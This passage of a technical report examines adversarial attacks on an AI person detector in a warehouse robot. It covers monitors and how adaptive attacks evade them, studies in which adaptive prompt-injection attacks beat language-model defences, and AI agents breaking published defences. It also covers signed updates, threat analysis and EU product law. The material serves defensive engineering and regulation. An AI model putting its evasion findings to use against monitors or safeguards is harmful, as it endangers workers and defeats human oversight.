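An input monitor examines each image for traces of manipulation, such as unusual fine patterns, and can stop the robot if it finds any. This leaves the detector and its accuracy unchanged. However, a monitor may miss traces its developers did not expect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes a simple monitor that caught nearly all the images AutoAttack produced, but other attacks succeeded against it much more often. A manufacturer that tested the monitor only with the standard benchmark would have thought it almost perfect.

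False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The robot's camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If the monitor wrongly rejected one in 1,000 and the robot stopped each time, the robot would stop needlessly 36 times an hour, and the staff would soon want to switch the monitor off. Requiring several alarms in a row before the robot stops would reduce needless stops but delay the response to a real attack.

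An output monitor checks whether the model's results make sense over time. A person detected four metres away cannot vanish from the middle of an aisle a tenth of a second later, so the robot should brake if the detection disappears. This works well against a pattern that hides the worker only some of the time. If the pattern hides the worker from the first image onwards, the monitor has no earlier detection to compare against.

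A second sensor can provide that comparison. If the laser scanner reports a solid object where the camera's detector finds an empty aisle, the robot can stop. If the designer lets either sensor stop the robot, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a worker but only one to cause a needless stop. With three sensors and a majority rule, the attacker has to deceive two in either case. These counts assume that the attacker must deceive each sensor separately, but the specially shaped objects that Cao and colleagues tested on driving software fooled a camera and a laser sensor at once. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that deceiving one sensor is not enough to hide a worker.

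### Testing with an informed attacker

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against one that takes the defence into account. For example, an attacker who owns one of the robots could search for a pattern that deceives both the detector and the monitor. The manufacturer has to choose its defence before the sale, and the attacker can respond at any time during the product's life. Testers therefore need to use adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence.

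The history of the field supports this demand. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites an early study in which adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods tested, and a later one in which they broke all thirteen defences tested, which had been published between 2018 and 2020. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which is more relevant to the warehouse robot, compared eleven defences on eleven object detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. Defences with complex or randomised models resisted these attacks relatively well.

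Defences for language models have done no better, which matters for robots that act on a language model's decisions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on its user's request by marking or repeating trusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

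Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and one could object that few people would make such an effort against a warehouse robot. They reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, and that a few days of rented computing time is no real barrier. The objection has some force when an attacker must repeat the work for every target, but less for a printed pattern, which an attacker can compute once and use against every robot of the same model.

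An adaptive attack is sometimes weaker than the unadapted version. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini 2.0, compared adapted and unadapted versions of three attacks on eight defences. The adapted version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight, testing with it alone would have underestimated the danger. On RobustBench, however, adapted attacks exposed weaknesses that the standard attack had missed. The model MeanSparse reached 75.28 per cent accuracy under the standard attack, which would have put it first, but an adapted attack lowered this to 73.10 per cent. Another model fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. Bunzel's comparison still gives the uncorrected figure for MeanSparse and calls it the most robust model.

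AI tools can carry out some of these tests. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the descriptions and code of published defences and asked the agents to break them. The best agent broke 21 per cent of real implementations. AI models have become much better at programming since then.

### Provenance and signed updates

None of these defences helps if someone replaces the model. To control provenance, the developer records where each data set and pre-trained model came from, who changed it and which finished model it went into. The developer also stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no one can feasibly create a different file to match. Anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the one recorded.

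This is evidence that the detector in the robot is the one the laboratory tested, but not that its training data were correct. Berghoff and colleagues recommend checking random samples of labels produced by outside firms or automatic tools. If an attacker had altered 100 labels in a set of 100,000 images, a random check of 1,000 images would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered label, though the checker might still take it for an ordinary mistake. If someone later finds a backdoor, the records show which other products contain the same data.

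Signed updates extend this protection to robots that customers already own. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the update file. Each robot holds a matching public key that can verify signatures but not create them, so taking a robot apart does not help an attacker forge an update. If one bit of the file has changed, verification fails and the robot does not install the file.

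The signature proves only that someone with the secret key approved the file, so if an intruder inserts harmful code before the manufacturer signs the update, the robot will accept it. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the robot has to reject versions older than its own. It should also verify the model file whenever it starts, in case someone has changed the file without using the update procedure. Within these limits, the guarantee is much stronger than any available for the detector itself, because it does not depend on which pictures the camera records.

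### What a manufacturer can claim

Berghoff and colleagues at the BSI found that adaptive attackers could get around any single published defence specific to AI, and that developers have to combine measures at several levels to achieve even a minimum of security. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by the BSI with German testing organisations and researchers, added that no combination reliably prevented adaptive attacks either. Combining measures is still worthwhile because each blocks only some routes of attack. A signature, for example, stops a forged model file but not an adversarial poster, which a patch certificate stops.

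A manufacturer can make its claims testable by setting a pass mark before the test. In a trial audit described in *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), the BSI required a traffic sign classifier to stay above 90 per cent accuracy under difficult conditions. The classifier exceeded 99 per cent on ordinary images but reached 78.72 per cent in heavy rain and 21.40 per cent under a standard digital attack, so it failed both the rain and attack tests. Passing the attack test would have let the manufacturer claim resistance to that attack at that strength, but a claim of resistance to attacks in general would have needed much more evidence.

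The results also do not give *s*, the chance that an attack on the robot succeeds. Accuracy under attack is measured on single images, but the robot needs only one correct detection during its approach, so *s* could be lower than the error rate on those images. It could also be higher, because the test images are only a sample and an attacker can choose the aisle, lighting and pattern that best suit the attack. To estimate *s*, the manufacturer would have to let informed testers attack the complete robot in staged encounters, and the estimate would hold only until someone found a better attack.

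The manufacturer of the warehouse robot might truthfully state that the robot installs only software signed with the manufacturer's key; that for 60 per cent of the test images, no single square patch covering up to 2.4 per cent of the image can change the detector's answer; and that testers who knew all the defences made the robot miss a person in 12 of 200 staged encounters. These figures are invented or borrowed from the traffic sign study, but each part of the statement gives a limit that a customer can check. No defence available today would justify the claim "Our AI is protected against adversarial attacks", which gives no such limit.

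## Analysing hazards and attacks together in product design

A manufacturer cannot promise that nobody will fool the person detector, so it has to decide how far the robot's safety should depend on the detector. To decide this, safety engineers start from the injury and work back to its causes, while security engineers start from the attacker and work forward to the damage. The two groups also use different ratings, which measure different things.

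### Starting from the injury

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a product could hurt someone and rate each one. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they rate severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often people are in a situation where it could happen) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avoid it). The worse the combined result, the stricter the requirements for the safety function. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, uses nearly the same three ratings.

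The robot's main hazard is striking a worker. The ratings given here for that hazard are illustrative. Severity is high because 300 kilograms of goods can crush a leg against a rack. Exposure is high because people walk in the aisles all day. Controllability is medium because a worker who sees the robot coming can step aside, but one kneeling with their back to it cannot. The stopping function therefore has to be very reliable.

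Industrial safety functions often achieve this with two channels, according to DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021). The machine goes into a safe state once it detects a fault in one of them. A second channel helps much less against an attacker who can defeat both, as the earlier calculation showed.

The ratings also become less valid under attack, except for severity, which stays more or less unchanged. Suppose a technician lies on the floor of a closed aisle once a year to repair a rack. If robots stray into that aisle only by accident, exposure is very low. But an intruder who can steer the robot can wait for the day of the repair and pick a moment when the technician is looking the other way.

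### Starting from the attacker

In a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles, engineers describe threat scenarios and rate the impact and feasibility of each. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists four levels of feasibility, from high for an attack that takes little effort to very low for one that takes a very great effort. Engineers can estimate the effort from five factors: the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, explains that the rating measures effort rather than probability because attackers choose the path that requires the least effort.

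The table applies the five factors to the camera-only robot. The points are invented and run from 0 (no obstacle for the attacker) to 3 (a serious obstacle). A total of up to 3 means high feasibility, 4 to 7 medium, 8 to 11 low, and 12 or more very low.

| Threat scenario | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the scene | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Medium |
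| Tampered model update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Medium |
| Takeover through the network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | High |

Making the pattern takes weeks of work and some training in machine learning, but anyone allowed into the aisle can hang it up. To tamper with the update, the attacker has to know the file format and reach the update server or a maintenance port. The takeover is easiest because this version of the robot has the same factory password for every customer, as the Yarbo mowers did.

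Careful analysts could disagree about these points. Since most stickers failed on commercial cars, one might give the pattern 3 points each for time and knowledge, which would make the total 9 and the feasibility low.

All three attacks can end with the robot striking a worker, so their impact is rated severe. But the rating doesn't reflect the difference in scale between an attack that uses a single poster and one that uses an update for the whole fleet.

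The lowest total matters most because attackers look for the easiest path. Signing the updates would force an attacker to steal the signing key, which might raise the second total from 6 to 13. This would help little while a known password allows an attack with a total of only 3. The manufacturer should therefore fix the password first, whereas with random faults, removing any one cause lowers the overall risk. Individual passwords and a separate network for the robots might raise the third total to 8, and the poster would then be the easiest attack. Adversarial training might raise the poster's total only from 6 to 7, given how often adapted attacks have beaten defences of the model itself.

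Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the next step in the analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. If the manufacturer decides to reduce a risk, it sets a "cybersecurity goal", such as "the robot installs only updates that the manufacturer has approved". If it decides to keep the risk or share it with someone else, it writes a "cybersecurity claim". For the robot, the manufacturer might write that the signing key could still be stolen, and that it accepts this risk because two employees have to unlock the key together. This puts the residual risk in writing, so a customer can dispute it.

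### A safeguard with fixed logic

The measures so far make attacks harder. A separate safeguard, such as the laser scanner from the earlier calculation, can also make a successful attack less harmful. The scanner cannot tell a worker from a carton, so its program applies two fixed rules to every object. If anything is in the robot's path within 2.5 metres, the robot may drive no faster than 0.3 metres per second. If anything is within 0.3 metres, the robot stops.

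With its stopping distance of one metre, the robot slows from full speed to 0.3 metres per second within 96 centimetres if it brakes evenly, which leaves about 1.5 metres between it and the worker. From that speed it can stop within another 4 centimetres. If it failed to stop, it would hit the worker with one twenty-fifth of the energy it has at full speed. None of this depends on the person detector, so the robot still stops even if an attacker completely fools the detector.

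In the earlier calculation, with an attack in one of 100,000 encounters, the attack term was 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the attacker can reach only the detector but always fools it, the robot fails only when the scanner happens to miss the worker too, which it does once in 1,000 encounters. The attack term then falls to 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the term for random failures.

A second learned model would probably protect the worker less well than a rule that reacts to any reflection. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends that redundant AI components differ in their training data, sensors, hardware and development teams, but adds that combining different models does not always protect a system sufficiently against adversarial attacks. In their experiments,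 Cao and colleagues fooled both learned models through an object's shape alone. Shape matters much less to the rule, though a material that absorbs or deflects the laser could still defeat it.

The safeguard also changes what the manufacturer has to prove. In the camera-only robot, the AI itself must be secure, because nothing else protects the worker. With the scanner, the safety case relies mainly on the security of the scanner, its program and its line to the brakes. This is far easier to establish, because an engineer can read the two rules and test them at every relevant distance and speed. DGUV Test requires a design of this kind, in which the safety-related part of the control always takes priority over the rest, including the AI. The manufacturer must also protect that part from tampering by outsiders and by the AI.

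### Where the safeguard fails

The advantage disappears if an attacker can reach both channels in the same way. In the table, "shared" means the scanner receives its settings and software from the same server and over the same network as the main computer. The feasibility ratings assume the better passwords, signed updates and adversarial training described above.

| Threat scenario | Feasibility | Impact, camera only | Impact, separate scanner | Impact, shared scanner |
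|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the scene | Medium | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tampered update | Very low | Severe | Moderate | Severe |
| Takeover through the network | Low | Severe | Moderate | Severe |

The scanner on the shared network still protects people against the poster, but not against an intruder who changes 2.5 metres to zero. Even a small share of such attacks is enough to invalidate the calculation. If one attack in fifty defeated both channels, the attack term would be at least 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the random term.

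An accurate sensor does not help if its warning has to pass through software that an attacker controls. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed a self-driving research vehicle and found that an attacker who falsified the data sent to the planning software, which sets the target speed, could crash the vehicle into obstacles that its laser sensors had detected. The robot's scanner therefore needs a direct connection to the brakes.

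Attackers can also exploit exceptions to the rules. The robot has to touch its load to pick it up, so the manufacturer must suspend the stopping rule at loading stations. If the robot recognises a station by a printed code on the floor, an attacker can put a copy of that code on the floor of an aisle.

Fixed limits also make trips slower. If cartons in an aisle force the robot to cover 10 of 60 metres at 0.3 metres per second, the trip takes about 67 seconds instead of 40. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that the system behaves like the limiter, and the benefit of the AI is lost. The warehouse manager might therefore ask for an option that lifts the speed limit whenever the detector classifies the object as a carton. But then a pattern that makes a worker look like a carton is again enough to cause an injury, so the detector has to be secure.

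Some products have no simple safeguard. No short rule can check whether a program has correctly identified a tumour in a medical scan, and a car on a motorway cannot brake for every reflection. In such cases the manufacturer has to show that the model withstands the attacks in its threat model, keep a person in a position to catch the errors, or restrict where customers may use the product. Because today's defences are weak, the last two options are often more credible.

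### Separate teams or one analysis

One way to organise this work is to divide it between security specialists and safety engineers. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), also known as TR 63069, gives guidance on using the functional safety standard IEC 61508 together with the industrial security standard IEC 62443. Its central concept is a "security environment", the area in which the safety functions operate. Security specialists protect this area so that safety engineers can concentrate on faults inside it. The two groups still have to coordinate, because the guide places their risk assessments within a higher-level one and includes an analysis of trade-offs.

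This division of labour lets each team keep the methods it knows, and the safety engineers do not have to repeat their analysis when a new flaw is found in the outer firewall, provided that the security team can fix it. But Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, criticises the guide's concept of a security environment as too strong and its method of security risk analysis as incomplete.

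Learned perception is another reason for doubt. A firewall can keep an intruder out of the robot's network, but it cannot filter what the camera captures in the aisle. The poster reaches the detector without crossing any boundary the security team guards, and the safety team may ignore it because it is an attack.

In a joint analysis, safety and security experts examine the same model of the product. Bloomfield and colleagues adapted the Hazop method, in which a team goes through every flow of data and asks what would happen if it deviated in certain ways. On the robot, for example, the detector's score could be missing, too low, late or out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues added further prompts for security and included experts from both fields, because estimating whether someone could exploit a weakness takes both kinds of knowledge.

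In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team first diagrams who or what controls the product, then looks for unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake for a person or braking sharply while carrying a tall load, and traces their possible causes. According to *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework*, STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, link these actions to hazards or security breaches. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) combines safety and security analysis differently, by separating an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. "The detector reports nobody" would then be a single entry, whether the cause is a frozen image, reflective film or a poster. This saves engineers work in assessing the consequences, but not in choosing remedies.

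The evidence that a joint analysis finds more is thin. The British defence laboratory Dstl paid for a trial in which specialists extended an existing software tool to cover STPA, security and human behaviour, and tested it on an app for tracking drone deliveries. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, some of whom developed the tool, report in *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* that significant requirements emerged where the disciplines met, and that some would not have been evident without the additional analysis.

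The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes the same trial more soberly. In about a week, the specialists produced 23 requirements for safety and human factors and 8 for security. Many of the requirements concerned the wider drone system rather than the app, and some security requirements prescribed a technical solution too early. Human factors and security experts occasionally disagreed about what "risk" meant. One engineer worked outside the shared tool, and the records meant to link each requirement to its reasons contained errors. No other team did the same task for comparison.

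For the robot, a mixed arrangement seems sensible. The security team can look after the server and the wireless network largely by itself, but both teams should examine the camera, the update process and the scanner together. A rail code of practice from NPSA, a British government authority for protective security, similarly limits the joint work to security threats that affect the safety of rail users. It leaves out privacy, theft and other matters with no direct effect on safety.

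### Attacks on AI in engineering standards

Until recently, functional safety standards barely covered AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, noted that established standards did not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. The report describes methods but does not set requirements.

TR 5469's advice on attacks fits the scanner design well. It says that engineers should evaluate the net effect of an attack on functional safety before choosing countermeasures. That effect depends on the rest of the system and on who could carry out the attack. Leaving out protection may be appropriate if the only people at risk are the possible attackers. This exception would not apply in the warehouse, because a worker could stick a pattern on a colleague's jacket. TR 5469 also describes adversarial training and methods that clean up the input. It notes that some published defences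 have failed, and says that engineers should test input-cleaning defences with patterns designed to work from many views.

A successor in several parts, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI-controlled system safe. Part 3 will contain examples and, according to the British standards body BSI, general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to a project listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A draft at this stage can still change considerably.

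For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), ISO/PAS 8800, addresses dangerous behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. This list does not include deliberate attacks, but the categories overlap because an adversarial example exploits a weakness in the model's output that existed before the attack. A carmaker that handles attacks only under ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has to make sure that its safety engineers also learn of such weaknesses.

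### When safety and security measures conflict

An emergency stop is a safety measure that an attacker can misuse. If any object within 0.3 metres stops the robot, someone can halt a whole fleet with a few cardboard boxes. Usually this only causes delays, but a robot that stops in front of an emergency exit can endanger people, and staff who lose patience may disable the scanner. Making the scanner less sensitive would reduce these stops but increase the risk to workers. A better solution is to let anyone stop the robot without a password, but allow only an authorised person standing next to it to cancel an emergency stop. An attacker can then still cause delays but cannot restart the robot remotely, as an intruder could with the Yarbo mowers.

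Remote stop commands are harder to deal with. If the robot obeys every stop command it receives by radio, an attacker can make it brake sharply at a chosen moment. If it obeys only authenticated commands, an expired key could block a genuine command. The designer could have the robot slow down gently when it receives an unauthenticated command, and brake hard only when triggered by the scanner or the button on the robot.

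Authentication may also increase operators' mental effort and delay urgent safety actions, as Thron and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot has pinned a worker against a rack, and a colleague has to log in before moving it back. Losing fifteen seconds to a forgotten password would matter a great deal. A mechanical lever that releases the brakes avoids this delay by letting people push the robot away by hand. An attacker could pull the lever too, but would have to be there in person and could move only one robot, slowly.

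The third conflict is that security flaws may need correcting faster than safety tests can be repeated. A code of practice on cyber security and safety from the IET, the British engineering institution, lists the "dynamic nature of cyber security" and the "static nature of safety analysis" among the difficulties. Attackers may use a serious flaw within two days of its publication. If the manufacturer has to repeat all 10,000 staged encounters before it releases the correction, at 200 a day, the tests take 50 days. Releasing the correction untested is not obviously safer, as the pacemaker update that disabled a few devices showed.

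Learned detectors are harder to correct than ordinary software, where engineers can often test only the part they changed. TR 5469 explains that training data added to deal with one risk can affect how the model handles others. Retraining the detector to resist one sticker may therefore make it worse at recognising kneeling workers. TR 5469 recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

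For the robot, this planning would mean separating the wireless software from the detector and the scanner, so that the manufacturer can correct the part most exposed to attack without repeating the 10,000 encounters. If the flaw is in the detector itself, the warehouse can limit all robots to 0.3 metres per second until the tests are finished. Each trip would take up to five times as long, but work could continue.

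## Cyber risk in general product safety and liability law

EU product safety law sets the conditions a maker must meet before selling a warehouse robot, and EU liability law determines who pays if the robot injures someone anyway. Until recently, neither covered cyberattacks in much detail.

The European Commission examined product safety and liability law in its 2020 report on AI, the Internet of Things and robotics. In its view, product safety already covered cyber risks, just as it covered mechanical, chemical and electrical ones. It also covered the loss of a connection, for example when a networked fire alarm goes offline and cannot warn anyone. A smartwatch and a car radio listed in the EU's alert system could therefore count as unsafe under rules that did not mention hacking.

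The European Commission found that EU safety law generally lacked specific mandatory requirements against cyber threats to users' safety, except in a few sectors such as medical devices, radio equipment and vehicles. An implied duty to protect against these threats is hard to enforce, because a manufacturer can dispute that it exists, and an authority has to argue in each case why a flaw such as a weak password makes a product dangerous. The Commission raised the possibility of explicit provisions, and three regulations now contain them.

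### Consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024. It is the fallback law for products that are meant for consumers or that consumers are likely to use. Businesses may sell such a product only if it is safe. Article 6 lists the factors for assessing safety. Where the nature of the product requires it, these include cybersecurity features that protect it against "external influences, including malicious third parties" that might affect its safety. Another factor is the product's ability to learn and change.

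This is close to the moderate reading of "precondition" described earlier, because a vulnerability matters if it could credibly lead to harm. An authority that objects to an insecure children's watch can now cite the text of the law. However, Article 6 does not require any particular measure, such as encryption, or set how long a manufacturer must supply updates.

The regulation excludes food, medicines and several other groups of products. If a product has its own EU safety law, as toys and machinery do, the regulation covers only the risks that law leaves out. The regulation does not cover the warehouse robot, because consumers do not buy it and are unlikely to use it.

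### Machinery

The robot falls under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Two parts of its Annex III deal with attacks.

Section 1.1.9, on tampering, requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical to the machine's safety, which must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". On the robot, these include the detector's model file and threshold, and the scanner's 2.5-metre limit. Because the rule covers intentional corruption, a checksum is not enough, and the manufacturer needs a digital signature or a message authentication code. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also show which safety software it is running and record any intervention in that software, whether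 legitimate or not.

Where the circumstances and risks call for it, section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement fits the poster in the aisle better than section 1.1.9 does, because the poster does not change any software.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" serve as a threat model by defining which attacks a manufacturer must consider. Researchers have for years published attacks that use printed patterns, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly dispute how strong an attack the robot must withstand.

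As a general principle, Annex III also requires a manufacturer to come as close as possible to meeting a requirement that the state of the art does not allow it to meet fully. The maker of the camera-only robot would have a weak argument for relying on this principle. Although no available defence protects a person detector against every pattern, the requirement applies to the machine's control system as a whole, and a scanner with fixed rules could stop the robot even if the detector failed.

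KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, an article by two German occupational safety experts, describes a way to combine protection against corruption with ordinary risk assessment. Engineers first list the machine's hazards without any protective measures, then add the measures, and finally protect those measures against corruption. The last step is often missing. The DGUV's research institute examined a range of machine controls and found that in many cases the emergency stop could be corrupted remotely with surprising ease.

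The article also calls for standards to address attacks on many machines at once. One lift that stops working is a nuisance, but an attack on every lift with the same control system could be a catastrophe. A risk assessment for a single machine can easily miss this risk, because wear and tear rarely makes all machines of one type fail on the same day.

The draft European standard prEN 50742 is meant to turn section 1.1.9 into practical requirements for products ranging from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools and lifting platforms. In 2025, KAN reported that a committee draft was due that summer and that the standard should ideally be finished before the regulation applies. While it remains a draft, it gives manufacturers no presumption of compliance. The Commission also plans to publish a guide to the regulation by January 2027, with one of five working groups dealing with corruption.

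### Who assesses the machine

Manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most machinery, but an independent body must take part in some cases. According to the European Parliament's summary, these exceptions include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with built-in systems of this kind that perform safety functions.

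Whether the warehouse robot is one of these exceptions depends on the word "self-evolving". If the detector kept learning from images it took in the aisles, an independent body would have to assess it. But the detector learned everything before the sale, and its internal numbers stay the same until the next update. On a literal reading, it does not evolve by itself, so the manufacturer could assess the robot without an independent body. On a broader reading, the word covers any behaviour that comes from training, including the detector's.

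The literal reading treats fixed models differently from those that keep learning, which is an odd distinction where attacks are concerned. A printed pattern can fool either kind, and a fixed model may even be an easier target because the attacker can test the attack on an identical copy. The Machinery Regulation also has a second list, with its own assessment procedures, which includes protective devices that detect people. A laser scanner sold separately for this purpose would be on that list, while a detector that uses a fixed model and is built into the robot would be on neither.

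The same distinction affects what investigators can find out after an accident. Every control system must allow for a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, and must keep each entry available for five years. Only autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. If the robot does not count as such a machine, its manufacturer could comply without keeping the record that would show why the detector missed a worker.

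### Products with digital elements

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) focuses on security rather than injury. It covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It also covers the manufacturer's remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. So if the robot's maker designed the software on the central server, that software is part of the product.

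Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and use the result at every stage from planning to maintenance. The purpose is to prevent incidents and limit their effects, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". This clause makes safety part of the security assessment. But it mentions only "users", which the act does not define, so it may not cover a worker who walks past the robot without operating it. The Machinery Regulation fills this gap for the robot by protecting anyone in a machine's danger zone.

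Annex I lists what the assessment must cover. Among other things, products need a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of their data, commands and programs against manipulation. They must also keep their essential functions available after an incident. A robot with one factory password for all customers would fail the access requirement, and one that installs unsigned updates would fail the manipulation requirement.

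The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to come onto the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The well-known general weakness of learned models to computed patterns probably does not meet that test, given how rarely the stickers worked on commercial cars. If it did, the requirement might ban all learned models. A published pattern that reliably hides workers from this particular robot probably would meet the test. If that pattern appeared after the sale, the manufacturer would have to deal with the weakness "without delay", but could do so in stages, for example by limiting the robots' speed at once and supplying a retrained detector after the safety tests.

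The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. A robot built to run for twelve years therefore needs about twelve years of support. Security updates must be free, except under some agreements on tailor-made products. They must also be kept separate from new functions where technically feasible. This separation matters for the robot because a new function might require safety tests that a small correction would not.

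Updates need not install automatically in industrial settings where this could interfere with operations. The warehouse staff may therefore decide when to install an update, which prevents a robot from restarting during a delivery but also lets them postpone the update for months.

The act does not apply to medical devices, cars or certified aviation products, which have their own security rules. It also excludes ships' equipment, products made only for defence or national security, and identical spare parts. Open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product must check it.

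The table shows how the three regulations apply to some ordinary products. "Remaining risks" means risks that no more specific EU safety law covers.

| Product | General Product Safety Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot mower for private gardens | Remaining risks | Yes | Yes |
| Children's smartwatch | Remaining risks | No | Yes |
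| Cordless drill without a data connection | Remaining risks | Yes | No |
| Passenger car | Remaining risks | No | No |

The Machinery Regulation also excludes aircraft, ships, tractors, machines for military use, and household appliances and IT equipment covered by EU electrical or radio law.

A product that falls under more than one law must comply with each of them. According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with it could help a machine manufacturer meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer must demonstrate this. Signing an update file, for example, counts towards compliance with both laws. Measures against an adversarial poster may count mainly towards the Machinery Regulation, although the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals expressly include adversarial attacks in the cybersecurity assessment of high-risk AI systems.

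The Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter conformity assessment for certain "important" products, including smart door locks, baby monitors and connected toys, but not mobile robots. The maker of a 300-kilogram robot may therefore be able to declare compliance with both laws without an outside check, while the maker of a smart lock has to use a recognised standard or involve an independent body.

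### Reporting, guidance and standards

The act's reporting duties are already in force, having taken effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report is due within 14 days after a correction or other remedy becomes available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

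These reports could eventually improve the poor data on how often attackers target products. They will be incomplete because the duty to report a vulnerability arises only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A demonstration with a volunteer, like the one with the Yarbo mower, would not meet this condition, and neither would a poster attack that investigators mistook for an ordinary detection error.

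The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market by then, but the other duties cover those products only if someone substantially modifies them. The relevant date is when each individual unit reaches the market. A robot first supplied in November 2027 could therefore still be in use in 2037 without ever having had to meet the Act's security requirements. It would still have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from about eleven months before the Act's main duties.

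In July 2026, the Commission published guidance on applying the act. According to The Brussels Times, the guidance explains which products the act covers, how to set support periods and what counts as a "substantial modification". It includes examples and focuses particularly on small companies. Under the act's recitals, a security update that only reduces risk is normally not a substantial modification, but a new function that changes the product's purpose or increases the risk can be one.

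The first standards followed on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, set out in EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2. More than 30 further standards are in preparation, many with detailed requirements for particular product types. Publication alone does not yet give manufacturers a presumption of compliance. The general principles do not specify how a manufacturer should test a person detector against attacks.

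### Liability for an attack

Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove the injury, a defect in the product and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

In 2020, the European Commission thought it unclear what level of security the public could expect under this rule. It also feared that manufacturers would more often invoke the defence that a defect did not exist when they put the product into circulation. If a vulnerability became known only years after the sale, the injured person might then receive nothing. Courts could also reduce compensation for people who had not installed a safety update.

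Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the old directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software is part of a device or sold separately. A company that supplied the robot's detector could therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is liable for damage caused by its defects.

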